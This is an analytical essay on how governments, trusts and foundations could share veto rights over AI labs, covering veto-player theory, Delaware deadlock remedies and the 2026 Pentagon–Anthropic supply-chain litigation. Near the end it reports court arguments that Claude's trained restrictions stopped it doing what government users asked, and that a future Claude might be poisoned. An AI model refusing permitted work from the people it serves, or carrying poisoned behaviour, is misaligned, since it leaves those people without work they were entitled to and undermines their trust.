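*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The theory can be used to work out which changes two veto players would both accept.

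Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how widely Larkfield releases a model, where 0 means nobody outside the company can use it and 1 means everybody can. The trust's ideal is 0.2, perhaps a release to a few hundred vetted security teams, and the government's is 0.8. Each prefers whichever of two points is closer to its ideal. If the model is unreleased, the trust will accept any release below 0.4, because that is closer to 0.2 than 0 is, and the government will accept any release at all. The two can therefore agree only on a release below 0.4.

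| Where the model starts | Trust (0.2) accepts | Government (0.8) accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unreleased | Anything below 0.4 | Anything above 0 | Moves up to 0.4 |
| 0.5, partly released | Anything below 0.5 | Anything above 0.5 | No change |
| 1, fully released | Anything below 1 | Anything above 0.6 | Moves down to 0.6 |

With the same two holders and vetoes, the model ends up at 0.4 or lower on the line if it starts unreleased, and at 0.6 or higher if it starts in general use.

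The result also depends on who makes the proposal, as the textbook chapter *Veto Players* points out. From a starting point of 0, the trust would propose 0.2 and the government would accept. If the government could propose, it would ask for just under 0.4. A special share lets its holder refuse but not propose, so the lab's board has the advantage of making the proposal.

Tsebelis also shows that an extra veto sometimes changes nothing. If Larkfield had a third veto player at 0.5, any change that the trust and the government both accepted would suit that player too. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A government veto matters only when the government's wishes fall outside the range of those who already have vetoes. A special share can outlast several administrations, so it may have no effect under one president and block almost everything under the next.

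In France, President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament and refused to sign the government's ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Volkswagen's managers looked for a similar way around Lower Saxony's veto.

The bargaining model leaves out two important features of real negotiations. A veto holder may reject an improvement in the hope of getting a better one, and the two sides may trade across issues. Starting from 0.5, the trust and the government cannot agree on any change if they discuss only how widely to release the AI model. They might still reach a deal that gives the government a wider release and the trust six more weeks of testing.

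### When a second reviewer helps

Unlike Tsebelis's veto players, who want different things, two reviewers may share a goal, such as releasing good models and stopping harmful ones, but make mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects such errors. It compares hierarchies, where a project has to pass one reviewer after another, with polyarchies, where any one reviewer can approve it.

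Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each passes 90% of good models and 30% of harmful ones. If both must approve a model, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good models and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of harmful ones get through. The withdrawal rule has the opposite effect, because a model stays in service unless both reviewers want to remove it. That happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of good models and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of harmful ones.

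| Rule | Good models available | Harmful models available |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve a release | 81% | 9% |
| Both must approve a withdrawal | 99% | 51% |
| Both must approve a release, but they always make the same mistakes | 90% | 30% |

Whether the second approval is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful models do. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are good and 20 are harmful. One reviewer would release 72 good models and 6 harmful ones, while two would release 64.8 and 1.8. The second reviewer therefore stops 4.2 harmful models but also 7.2 good ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a harmful release is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a good one.

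If the government's reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the foundation's, the second approval only adds delay. If the verdicts are identical for half of the models and independent for the rest, 19.5% of harmful models get through, about twice as many as if all the verdicts were independent.

There is a serious risk that the foundation and the government will make the same mistake, because both may rely on the lab's own test results. A test that misses a dangerous ability will mislead them both. They should therefore run at least some of their own tests and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. This takes staff and time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) lists the hours spent on decisions as one of the drawbacks of committees.

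### What a Delaware court can do

Delaware law has its own remedy for deadlock. Any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company disputes, to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes over some of the powers of running the company. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* gives three grounds:

- a split among the stockholders has kept them from replacing directors whose terms are over;
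- the directors are so divided that the board cannot act, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result, and the stockholders cannot end the division;
- the company has abandoned its business and failed to wind itself up within a reasonable time.

A government with a single special share would be a stockholder and could apply, as could Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation. But a veto seldom creates either of the first two kinds of division. If every director supports a merger and the government refuses its consent, the directors are not divided. A custodian ordinarily exercises the board's powers, which do not include consenting on the government's behalf.

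The remedy works better when a board splits evenly. The sewage-technology company Applied Cleantech had six board seats, and its founder, Refael Aharon, could in practice fill three. He left one empty until he feared that the other directors had a majority against him, then gave it to his brother-in-law. The board split three to three on whether to sue a business partner. Laster (2017), in *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, appointed a custodian to vote as a seventh director, call meetings and set the agenda. He stressed that nobody has a right to a custodian, and he quoted an earlier ruling that "deadlock, itself, is not an injustice", so the court has to look at the harm the deadlock is causing.

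A court can even order the sale of a profitable company to break a deadlock. The founders of the translation firm TransPerfect, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its only two directors. Elting owned half of the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the other half. Elting and Shawe held up each other's decisions on hiring, pay and acquisitions, which the trial judge called "mutual hostaging". Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the company made none after 2013.

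In *Shawe v. Elting*, the trial judge considered doing nothing, adding a custodian to break ties, or selling the company. He rejected the tie-breaker because the founders were young and the court might have had to supervise them for decades. Seitz (2017), writing for a majority of Delaware's Supreme Court, upheld the sale but said courts should use this remedy reluctantly and only after considering milder ones.

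Custodianship can be very slow. The court denied TransPerfect an interim custodian before trial, although both its directors and its stockholders were deadlocked (*Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014). After the court ordered the company's sale, Shawe filed a series of lawsuits against Elting, her husband, her advisers and the custodian, according to a later opinion from the Delaware Courts. The Supreme Court approved the final sale on 3 May 2018, almost four years after Elting asked for a custodian (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018).

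Appointing a custodian with narrower powers can be much quicker. In *NCP US Terminals LP v. Odfjell Terminals US Holdings, LLC* (McCormick, 2026), decided in August, two investors each chose half of the board of a chemical storage company. One refused to extend a loan due to expire on 18 March 2025, and the other refused to pay out profits. Both sued on 23 December 2024. At the judge's urging, they agreed to a custodian with power over the refinancing alone, whom the court appointed 39 days later. The company signed its new loan on 14 March, four days before the old one expired.

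McCormick also found that both investors had used their rights as leverage in a dispute over a buyout, but that refusing the payouts breached neither the agreement nor its implied duty of good faith. The company was a limited liability company, where contracts carry even more weight than in a corporation. Even so, a lab should not expect a judge to intervene when a government withholds consent to gain something else, unless the charter limits the reasons for refusing.

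### Six remedies for three disputes

Three disputes show where each remedy is useful. In the first, the government blocks a merger that the OpenAI Foundation wants. In the second, the directors elected by the Trust at Anthropic refuse a release that the government wants. In the third, the Trust and the government reject each other's board nominees.

| Remedy | Blocked merger | Refused release | Rejected nominees |
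|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed consent: silence by a deadline counts as approval | Prevents stalling, but not a refusal | Dangerous | Useful, with a limit on refusals |
| Escalation: more senior people take over the dispute | Useful if the terms can change | Useful for a partial release | Limited use |
| Expert's ruling: a specialist decides a question of fact | Best remedy, if the objection is factual | Useful for measuring risk | Useful for checking qualifications |
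| Casting vote: one person breaks the tie | Cancels the government's veto | Cancels the Trust's majority | Workable if a neutral body holds it |
| Custodian: a court appoints an outsider | Probably not available | Only if the board ties | Possibly available, but slow |
| Forced buyout: one side must sell to the other | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

#### The government blocks a merger

In this example, OpenAI Group has 90 days of cash left and agrees to merge with a large American cloud company. The foundation supports the deal because it would keep its Class N rights in the merged company. The cloud company's owners would hold 55% of the shareholder votes, so the deal needs the government's consent even under a narrow special share. The Secretary of Commerce refuses on day 25, giving a reason the charter permits: the buyer could not protect OpenAI's model weights from theft.

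Without agreement, the merger doesn't happen. A healthy company could survive that, but this one would run out of money. In Tsebelis's model the status quo is fixed, whereas here it gets worse every week. The pressure falls mostly on the foundation because the government has no money in the company.

Deemed consent doesn't help because the Secretary answered in time. It only guaranteed an answer within 30 days, which still matters when the lab has 90 days of cash.

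An expert's ruling suits this dispute well because whether the buyer can keep the weights safe is largely a question of fact. A security specialist whom both sides had chosen in advance could inspect the buyer's systems and answer it within about three weeks. If the Secretary had cited only "national security" in general, the specialist would have had nothing definite to decide.

Escalation could run at the same time, and the Secretary and the foundation's chair might agree to keep the weights in OpenAI's own data centres for two years. A stronger form lets someone overrule the refusal. In *Wagner v. BRP*, a 2024 Delaware case, a company had promised its founder a say over certain decisions, but a committee could override his refusal. The judge relied on that committee in rejecting the claim that the arrangement took too much power from the board. He still struck down the founder's vetoes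 over officers and charter changes, on other grounds. A government is unlikely to let a lab's directors overrule it, but it might accept a panel that both sides appointed.

A casting vote is a poor remedy for deadlock here. It would let the foundation override the government's veto if the foundation held it, and a neutral holder would in effect decide who controls OpenAI.

A custodian is probably unavailable because the directors all agree. Insolvency would not change this. It lets the court appoint a receiver, but it is not itself one of the three grounds. Seitz notes that federal bankruptcy courts handle most insolvent companies, and a bankruptcy sale might suit neither the foundation nor the government.

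The two sides could instead plan for a cash shortage by borrowing the idea of a limited custodian from the chemical storage case. The charter could name a custodian whose only power is to arrange six months of emergency loans without either side's consent. If the sides then failed to agree, the company would stay independent and solvent and have time to find another buyer.

The government should also check that a merger cannot erase its special share, because a merger can replace a company's charter. The foundation can already refuse harmful charter changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), and the special share needs the same wording.

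#### The Trust's directors refuse a release

Anthropic has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The government wants it released so that companies can fix their software before attackers exploit the flaws. The four Trust directors think attackers would benefit more and vote against the release. The other three vote for it.

The board has voted four to three against releasing the model, so it stays unreleased. This is a disagreement but not a deadlock, because the board has reached a decision. The government cannot use its share because there is no approved release to veto, and a court has no deadlock to break.

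Deemed consent has no role here either, because the Trust's directors vote and do not hold a consent right. If a designer gave the Trust a consent right over releases, a missed deadline should leave the model unreleased. Under deemed consent with a 30-day deadline, if safety testing took 35 days, the Trust's silence would count as consent to release the model before testing was finished.

Escalation is more promising. The government may have classified evidence about an imminent attack that it cannot show to the whole board. It could brief the trustees, if they have clearance, and the trustees could then replace their directors or ask them to reconsider. From this starting point, both sides would accept a release of up to 0.4 on Tsebelis's line. That might mean that for three months, only the companies that maintain the most widely used software get the model.

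An expert could measure how often the model's safeguards fail and how much the model would help an unskilled attacker. If the two sides disagree only about those facts, the measurements may end the dispute. The measurements can't determine how much risk is worth taking, which depends on the directors' judgement and legal duties.

Giving the government a casting vote would take away the Trust's majority on the decision where it matters most. Giving it to a neutral party would let an outsider decide every disputed release, and the two sides would probably fight over who that should be.

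Such a clause can itself help cause a deadlock if it is poorly worded. Farrell Fritz's *Can a Deadlock Resolution Provision Cause Deadlock?* describes a company, IDS, whose agreement replaced any manager who had a conflict of interest with an independent voter. But the agreement didn't define a conflict of interest or specify who decided whether one existed, and the clause helped cause a deadlock. A clause that brings in a neutral voter for "safety disputes" would need to specify who decides whether a dispute is about safety.

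If one of the Trust's seats were empty, the board might split three to three. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote would then settle the matter, if that power survived the listing. If it did not, someone could ask a court for a custodian, but would have to show that the business faced irreparable injury. Delaying one model would rarely meet that test. A judge might also hesitate because, as in TransPerfect, a custodian who broke one tie could soon have to break another, since labs release new models every few months.

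#### Each side refuses the other's nominee

Anthropic's board has grown to nine seats. The Trust elects five directors, the general vote elects three and the government chooses one. The Trust and the government can each reject the other's nominees. When the terms of two Trust directors and the government's director expire, each side rejects everyone the other proposes.

| Default | Trust | General vote | Government |
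|---|---|---|---|
| Old directors stay until successors arrive | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Seats stay empty | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Leaving seats empty would deprive the Trust of its majority, so the government could gain by rejecting everyone, even though it would lose its own director. Keeping the old directors in office, which is Delaware's ordinary rule, is clearly better. But if the Trust wanted to replace two directors who had stopped caring about safety, the government could keep them in office by rejecting their successors.

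Directors who stay on because of a deadlock can also leave. The four siblings who owned the convenience-store company Cumberland Farms could not agree on a board in 1998, so its nine directors stayed on. According to FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election*, the five who were not family members left during 1999, and only the four siblings remained.

A custodian is more plausible in this dispute than in the other two. The first ground for appointing one is that stockholders have failed to elect successors, and Seitz confirms that this ground does not require proof of irreparable injury. In the Cumberland Farms case (opinion on FindLaw), the judge appointed a custodian after another failed election, at a meeting the court had ordered. Three years later the court authorised an auction of the company, although by then the owners had agreed to a sale.

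The Trust and the government could not be sure of getting a custodian. A judge might decide that the Trust had elected its directors properly and lacked only the government's consent, which is different from a divided vote. Someone could also try to change who could vote before the court acted. According to an opinion from the Delaware Courts, one of two equal owners of UIP, a property company, asked for a custodian, and the other then ended the tie by having the company sell new voting shares to an executive. This would fail at Anthropic because Class A shareholders cannot fill the Trust's seats, however many new shares are issued.

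Deemed consent is the best remedy for deadlock over nominees. Each side could have 30 days to reject a candidate in writing for a listed reason, such as a financial conflict or a failed security check, and silence would count as consent. After two rejections, the third candidate would take the seat if an independent lawyer found that they met the listed conditions. This gives the nominating side an incentive to put forward two weak candidates before the one it wants, but it does fill the seat. Alternatively, a neutral body, such as a scientific academy, could choose from a list of three.

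Escalation would probably end in a trade, with each side accepting the other's nominee. That would be quick, but each side might accept someone it had good reason to reject. Dropping the mutual vetoes would avoid the dispute.

### Why a buyout suits neither side

Private investors often settle a deadlock by separating. An investor in the start-up Genitrix negotiated a "put right" to make the company buy its interest (Potter Anderson's *Fisk Ventures LLC*). The chemical storage company, by contrast, had a call right, which let one owner buy out the other at 85% of fair value if the other committed a serious breach and did not repair it within 60 days. If there is no workable exit, a court may dissolve the business, as Strine did in 2004 in *Haley v. Talcott*, which involved two equal owners of a limited liability company.

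A buyout works for investors because money can replace what they give up, but money may not serve the purpose for which a charity holds control. If the 85% clause applied to the OpenAI Foundation's stake, worth close to $200 billion, the foundation would receive about $170 billion and lose its say over the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that control over how OpenAI develops AI is so important to the charity's purpose that giving it up would breach the duty to its beneficiaries. The $170 billion could fund a great deal of safety research and medicine, but the foundation could not use a grant to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

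A buyer would get even less at Anthropic. The Trust's Class T share has no claim on profits, and its trustees have no financial interest to compensate, so the payment would buy only the removal of a safeguard.

A government's special share has no obvious price, since it pays no dividend and nobody else may hold it. To cancel the share, a lab would pay at most what it expected to gain from doing things the government would have blocked. A buyout clause would therefore give the government a reason to refuse consent until the lab paid, and the richest labs a way to escape oversight.

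Making the government the buyer would be no better. In one common kind of buyout clause, one owner names a price, and the other must either sell its stake or buy the first owner's stake at that price. A foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in the lab could not raise enough cash to buy, so a government with money from Congress could name a low price and take control.

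## Whose purpose prevails when the government and the mission diverge

A government can oppose a lab's mission as a lawmaker or as a shareholder, but it has much more power as a lawmaker. A valid federal law overrides any company's charter, including the mission. A special share is only a right within the charter, so its holder has no higher standing than the foundation or the Trust. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI is the best real test so far of which purpose prevails, although the government held no share in the company.

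### The order of authority

Four layers of rules bind an American AI lab, and each gives way to those above it:

1. the Constitution, valid federal laws and lawful orders under those laws;
2. state law, including Delaware's company law and the charity law of Delaware and California;
3. the charter, which contains both the mission and any special share;
4. bylaws and contracts with shareholders.

When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's directors could not have ignored the order by arguing that the mission required them to. Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly make a company break the law as disloyal, even if the company profits, and would probably not make an exception for lawbreaking that served a public benefit. This applies only to lawful orders, so a cabinet secretary's demand does not bind the directors unless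 a statute supports it.

Congress could move a special share to the top layer by creating it in a statute, as the Sanders bill would do with its 50% stake. A share that a company issues through an ordinary charter amendment stays in the third layer, alongside the mission.

Suppose Larkfield's charter commits the company to benefiting humanity and also requires the government's consent for a merger. If the government refuses a merger that the directors think would benefit humanity, the directors cannot go ahead, because Delaware courts generally let a specific provision prevail over a general one. The same courts read the special rights of preferred shares narrowly, so a vague veto probably wouldn't cover a decision that its drafters failed to name. The government's veto therefore prevails on the decisions it clearly lists, and the directors follow the mission as they understand it on everything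 else.

### What directors and trustees owe

Even when the charter permits a decision, the people making it must act loyally and with care. Their role determines to whom they owe these duties and who can sue them.

| Role | Main duty | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|
| Director of OpenAI Group or Anthropic | Balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit; at OpenAI, consider only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders, who need a minimum stake to sue over the balancing |
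| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Use the foundation's powers loyally and carefully for its charitable purpose | The attorneys general |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Trust | Carry out the Trust's purpose | Anthropic, and groups of its stockholders with large, long-held stakes |
| Government with a special share | Whatever the charter or a contract states | The company, so far as the government's immunity allows |

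These duties matter most when the government wants something in exchange for its consent. For example, it might offer to approve a merger worth $10 billion to OpenAI's shareholders if the company drops a safety limit on military use. OpenAI Group's directors could not count the $10 billion as a reason to drop the limit. The foundation's directors, who must also approve the merger, would have to explain how the bargain served the charity.

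Anthropic's directors could weigh the stockholders' gain against the risk, and a judge would probably defer to their choice if it was informed and disinterested. The trustees would have no vote on the bargain and could only replace the directors. No public official could sue the trustees for failing to replace them, and some of the stockholders who could sue might be pleased with the merger.

### Whether the government would owe duties too

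A government with a special share and no votes falls well below Delaware's threshold for a controlling shareholder. Even above the threshold, a controlling shareholder's duty would be a weak restraint on a veto, because a veto only blocks changes. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, a Delaware judge reasoned that a controlling shareholder may freely vote against a change, but must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence when it uses its power to make one.

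Federal interests can also displace the duty altogether. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, in return for a stake of almost 80% that a trust held for the Treasury's benefit. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued the bank for breaching a controller's duties under Delaware law. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2014 because those duties would have conflicted with the bank's task of protecting the economy. The case arose from an emergency rescue, so the ruling may not extend to a share that a healthy lab issues voluntarily. Still, it is a reason to doubt that Delaware's duties would make a government put the lab's interests first.

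Immunity is a further obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people seek damages from the federal government for many wrongful acts, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, as most refusals of consent would. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. A judge might use it to review a refusal by the Secretary of Commerce, but the government could argue that it acted as a shareholder, not a regulator. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency, so a share that names the President, as the broad version for Larkfield does, would leave even less room for review.

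#### Consent rights by contract

Delaware's 2024 amendment, section 122(18), lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder by contract that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's consent. A government with one share, or about to receive one, could therefore obtain a veto. The board must decide what the company should get in return, and the contract cannot contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. The contract also does not release directors from their duties, so a shareholder could still argue that they were disloyal in agreeing to it.

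In January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling on the investment bank Moelis that had prompted the amendment. The court found that the pension fund had sued too late and did not decide whether the bank's arrangements were valid. Anyone who thinks a government's consent rights take too much power from a lab's board therefore has reason to sue promptly.

### Why one veto does not make a lab part of the state

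The US Constitution restricts the government but mostly not private companies. If a government share turned a lab into part of the state, users could bring free-speech claims over what its models refuse to write. The lab would probably also lose its own free-speech rights against the government, which Anthropic relied on in 2026.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1995. Michael Lebron, an artist, had arranged to put a political advertisement on a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The passenger railway Amtrak rejected it, and he sued under the First Amendment. Amtrak replied that the law creating it had declared it not to be a government agency. The Court held that Congress could not free Amtrak from the Constitution with a label. A corporation is part of the government for this purpose when three things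 are true:

- the government created it by a special law;
- it exists to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The President appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors. The Court distinguished Amtrak from the freight railway Conrail, where the government's board majority was temporary and protected its interests as a lender. Lebron's victory was limited because a lower court later upheld Amtrak's ban on political advertisements in the disputed advertising space.

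OpenAI and Anthropic would fail all three parts of this test if the government held only a narrow special share. Private founders created them under general company law, their stated purposes are not the government's, and the government would appoint nobody. Even a veto over directors would not let it choose them. The Sanders bill would come closer to meeting the test, since its fund might elect half or more of a board, but it would still be taking over privately founded companies.

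A company's decision can count as government action even if the company itself is not part of the government. The Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that the state is responsible for a private choice that it coerces or significantly encourages. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Court confirmed that officials may not pressure companies into punishing speech on their behalf. If a president refused to consent to a merger until a lab made its models describe the administration more favorably, the lab would have a constitutional claim despite the charter.

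### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

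In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

#### Each side's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It said dropping the limits would erode the purpose its founders had set it up to serve. Dario Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

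The Pentagon mainly argued that armed forces cannot depend on a tool whose maker decides what it is for. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

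The accusation has some merit, because a soldier who has to call a supplier for permission is not fully in command. But Anthropic's "veto" was much weaker than a special share. It was only a contract term, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. The Pentagon could also buy from other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many, whereas a company cannot choose a different government to hold its special share.

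#### The sanctions

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. This second threat implied that the Pentagon could not do without a company it was also threatening to label a danger.

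Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Formal decisions followed in early March under two different laws. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the contract was worth.

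The US government did not act with a single purpose. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April there were reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because challenges under the two supply-chain laws go to different courts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. The judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

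On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it and had not first given Anthropic a chance to respond. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that a future version of Claude might be poisoned.

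On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit went the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713, the law in that case, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

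On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a part of the opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon hired it in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not reach the free-speech question.

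The majority's chronology explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. It explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all, which was part of the California case. The email of 4 March supports both courts to some extent. It suggests that the dispute really was about contract terms, but officials were close to signing with Anthropic, which would be unlikely if they believed it was a saboteur.

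| Measure | Result in court |
|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic | Unconstitutional retaliation, according to Lin, who ruled against every agency in the case that had acted on it |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713 | Lawful, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority |

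The last measure alone lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary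 when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. In late November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by early December.

Neither side imposed its purpose on the other. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers so it could use AI without them. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. If restrictions that a company openly trains into a model can count, any lab with a mission may endanger its government business by building that mission into its product.

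#### If the government had held a share

A narrow special share, which requires government consent on four matters, would have changed little. None of those matters covers the terms on which a lab sells its models, so the government could not have used the share to demand "all lawful uses". The share would have given the government some leverage later in the year, when Anthropic prepared its stock market listing, because giving the founders' company a majority of the general vote would have needed consent. But to refuse, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to give a reason listed in the charter, and the list would not have included a dispute over military contracts.

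The narrow version might also have let the Commerce Department veto a Pentagon purchase. Anthropic hands its military models over to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot control them afterwards. If one of those models was among the company's five most capable, its delivery would have needed the Commerce Department's consent.

In the dispute, a broad share would have let the President hold up most of Anthropic's business until it signed the contract, although he still could not have ordered it to sign. In April 2026, only weeks after defying the Pentagon, Anthropic began giving Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and fix security flaws. Under a broad share, it would have needed the President's consent for this, each later release and the new charter for the listing.

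Anthropic would also have had a weaker case in court. The February sanctions rested on statutes, which gave judges a standard to apply, and on angry public statements, which Lin treated as evidence of retaliation. A president who left requests unanswered would have created almost no record. The company could still have argued that he was punishing its speech. The government would have replied, as it did successfully in Washington, that the dispute was over a contract term, and it could have added that Anthropic had agreed to the veto in its own charter.

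### A federal shareholder against the state attorneys general

At OpenAI, a disagreement over the mission could set the federal government against California and Delaware, whose attorneys general enforce the foundation's charitable purpose. A federal shareholder would not be obliged to share that purpose.

The federal government and an attorney general would sometimes object to the same decision. If the foundation wanted to sell control of OpenAI to a company they both disliked, the government could refuse consent and the attorney general could sue, and either might be enough to stop the sale. The federal government could not use a veto to replace the mission with a goal such as American leadership in AI. If the foundation agreed to that change, the attorneys general would have 21 days to challenge it.

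The case is harder when an attorney general wants something to happen. Suppose a court in San Francisco finds that OpenAI has wrongly weakened the foundation's control and orders the company to restore it by amending the charter. The special share requires federal consent for any change in who chooses most of the directors, and the Secretary of Commerce refuses to give it. OpenAI would have to disobey either the court or its own charter.

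State law ranks above a charter, so the attorney general should have the better argument if the share is an ordinary charter right. But a state court generally cannot order the federal government to consent, and federal officials can usually move a case against them to federal court. OpenAI Group is also a Delaware company, and a Delaware judge might read the share differently from a Californian one. If Congress had created the share through a statute clear enough to override state charity law, the federal government would probably win.

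The political conditions for such a conflict exist. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Charity law is much older and more general than the laws the order targets, but a federal official who wanted control of OpenAI's direction might well see a state attorney general as another obstacle.

A designer can avoid most of this by adding one sentence to the charter stating that the company needs no federal consent to obey a court order enforcing the foundation's purpose or its agreements with the attorneys general. The federal government would lose little, because it could still raise its objections with the judge.

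### Who can claim to represent humanity

Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument also applies to trustees. American voters can remove a president, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its trustees, who choose their own successors. If an AI system could transform everyone's work and safety, it seems wrong for a handful of private appointees to make the final decision about what benefits humanity.

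An election gives a government authority that no trust can claim. That authority is strongest over the state's own conduct, such as what its soldiers may do, and over risks that fall mainly on its own citizens. Amodei conceded much of this when he agreed that military decisions belong to the military. But the government's authority does not by itself oblige a company to help with every lawful decision. A company can decline to help without taking over the government's role, just as a printer can decline to print a government's leaflets.

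The main reply is that a nation's interest differs from humanity's. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. People elsewhere could suffer from an American model that helps attackers or directs weapons, but they cannot vote in American elections. Many political philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it, and by that standard an American president represents humanity only slightly better than a board of trustees does. A president also has a duty to put Americans first, whereas the trustees' purpose requires them to consider everyone.

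This reply is weaker in practice, because a written purpose does not make the people who carry it out impartial. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected Americans, while its military terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The four trustees it named in 2026 made their careers largely in American institutions. The officials who enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity answer to the voters of California and Delaware.

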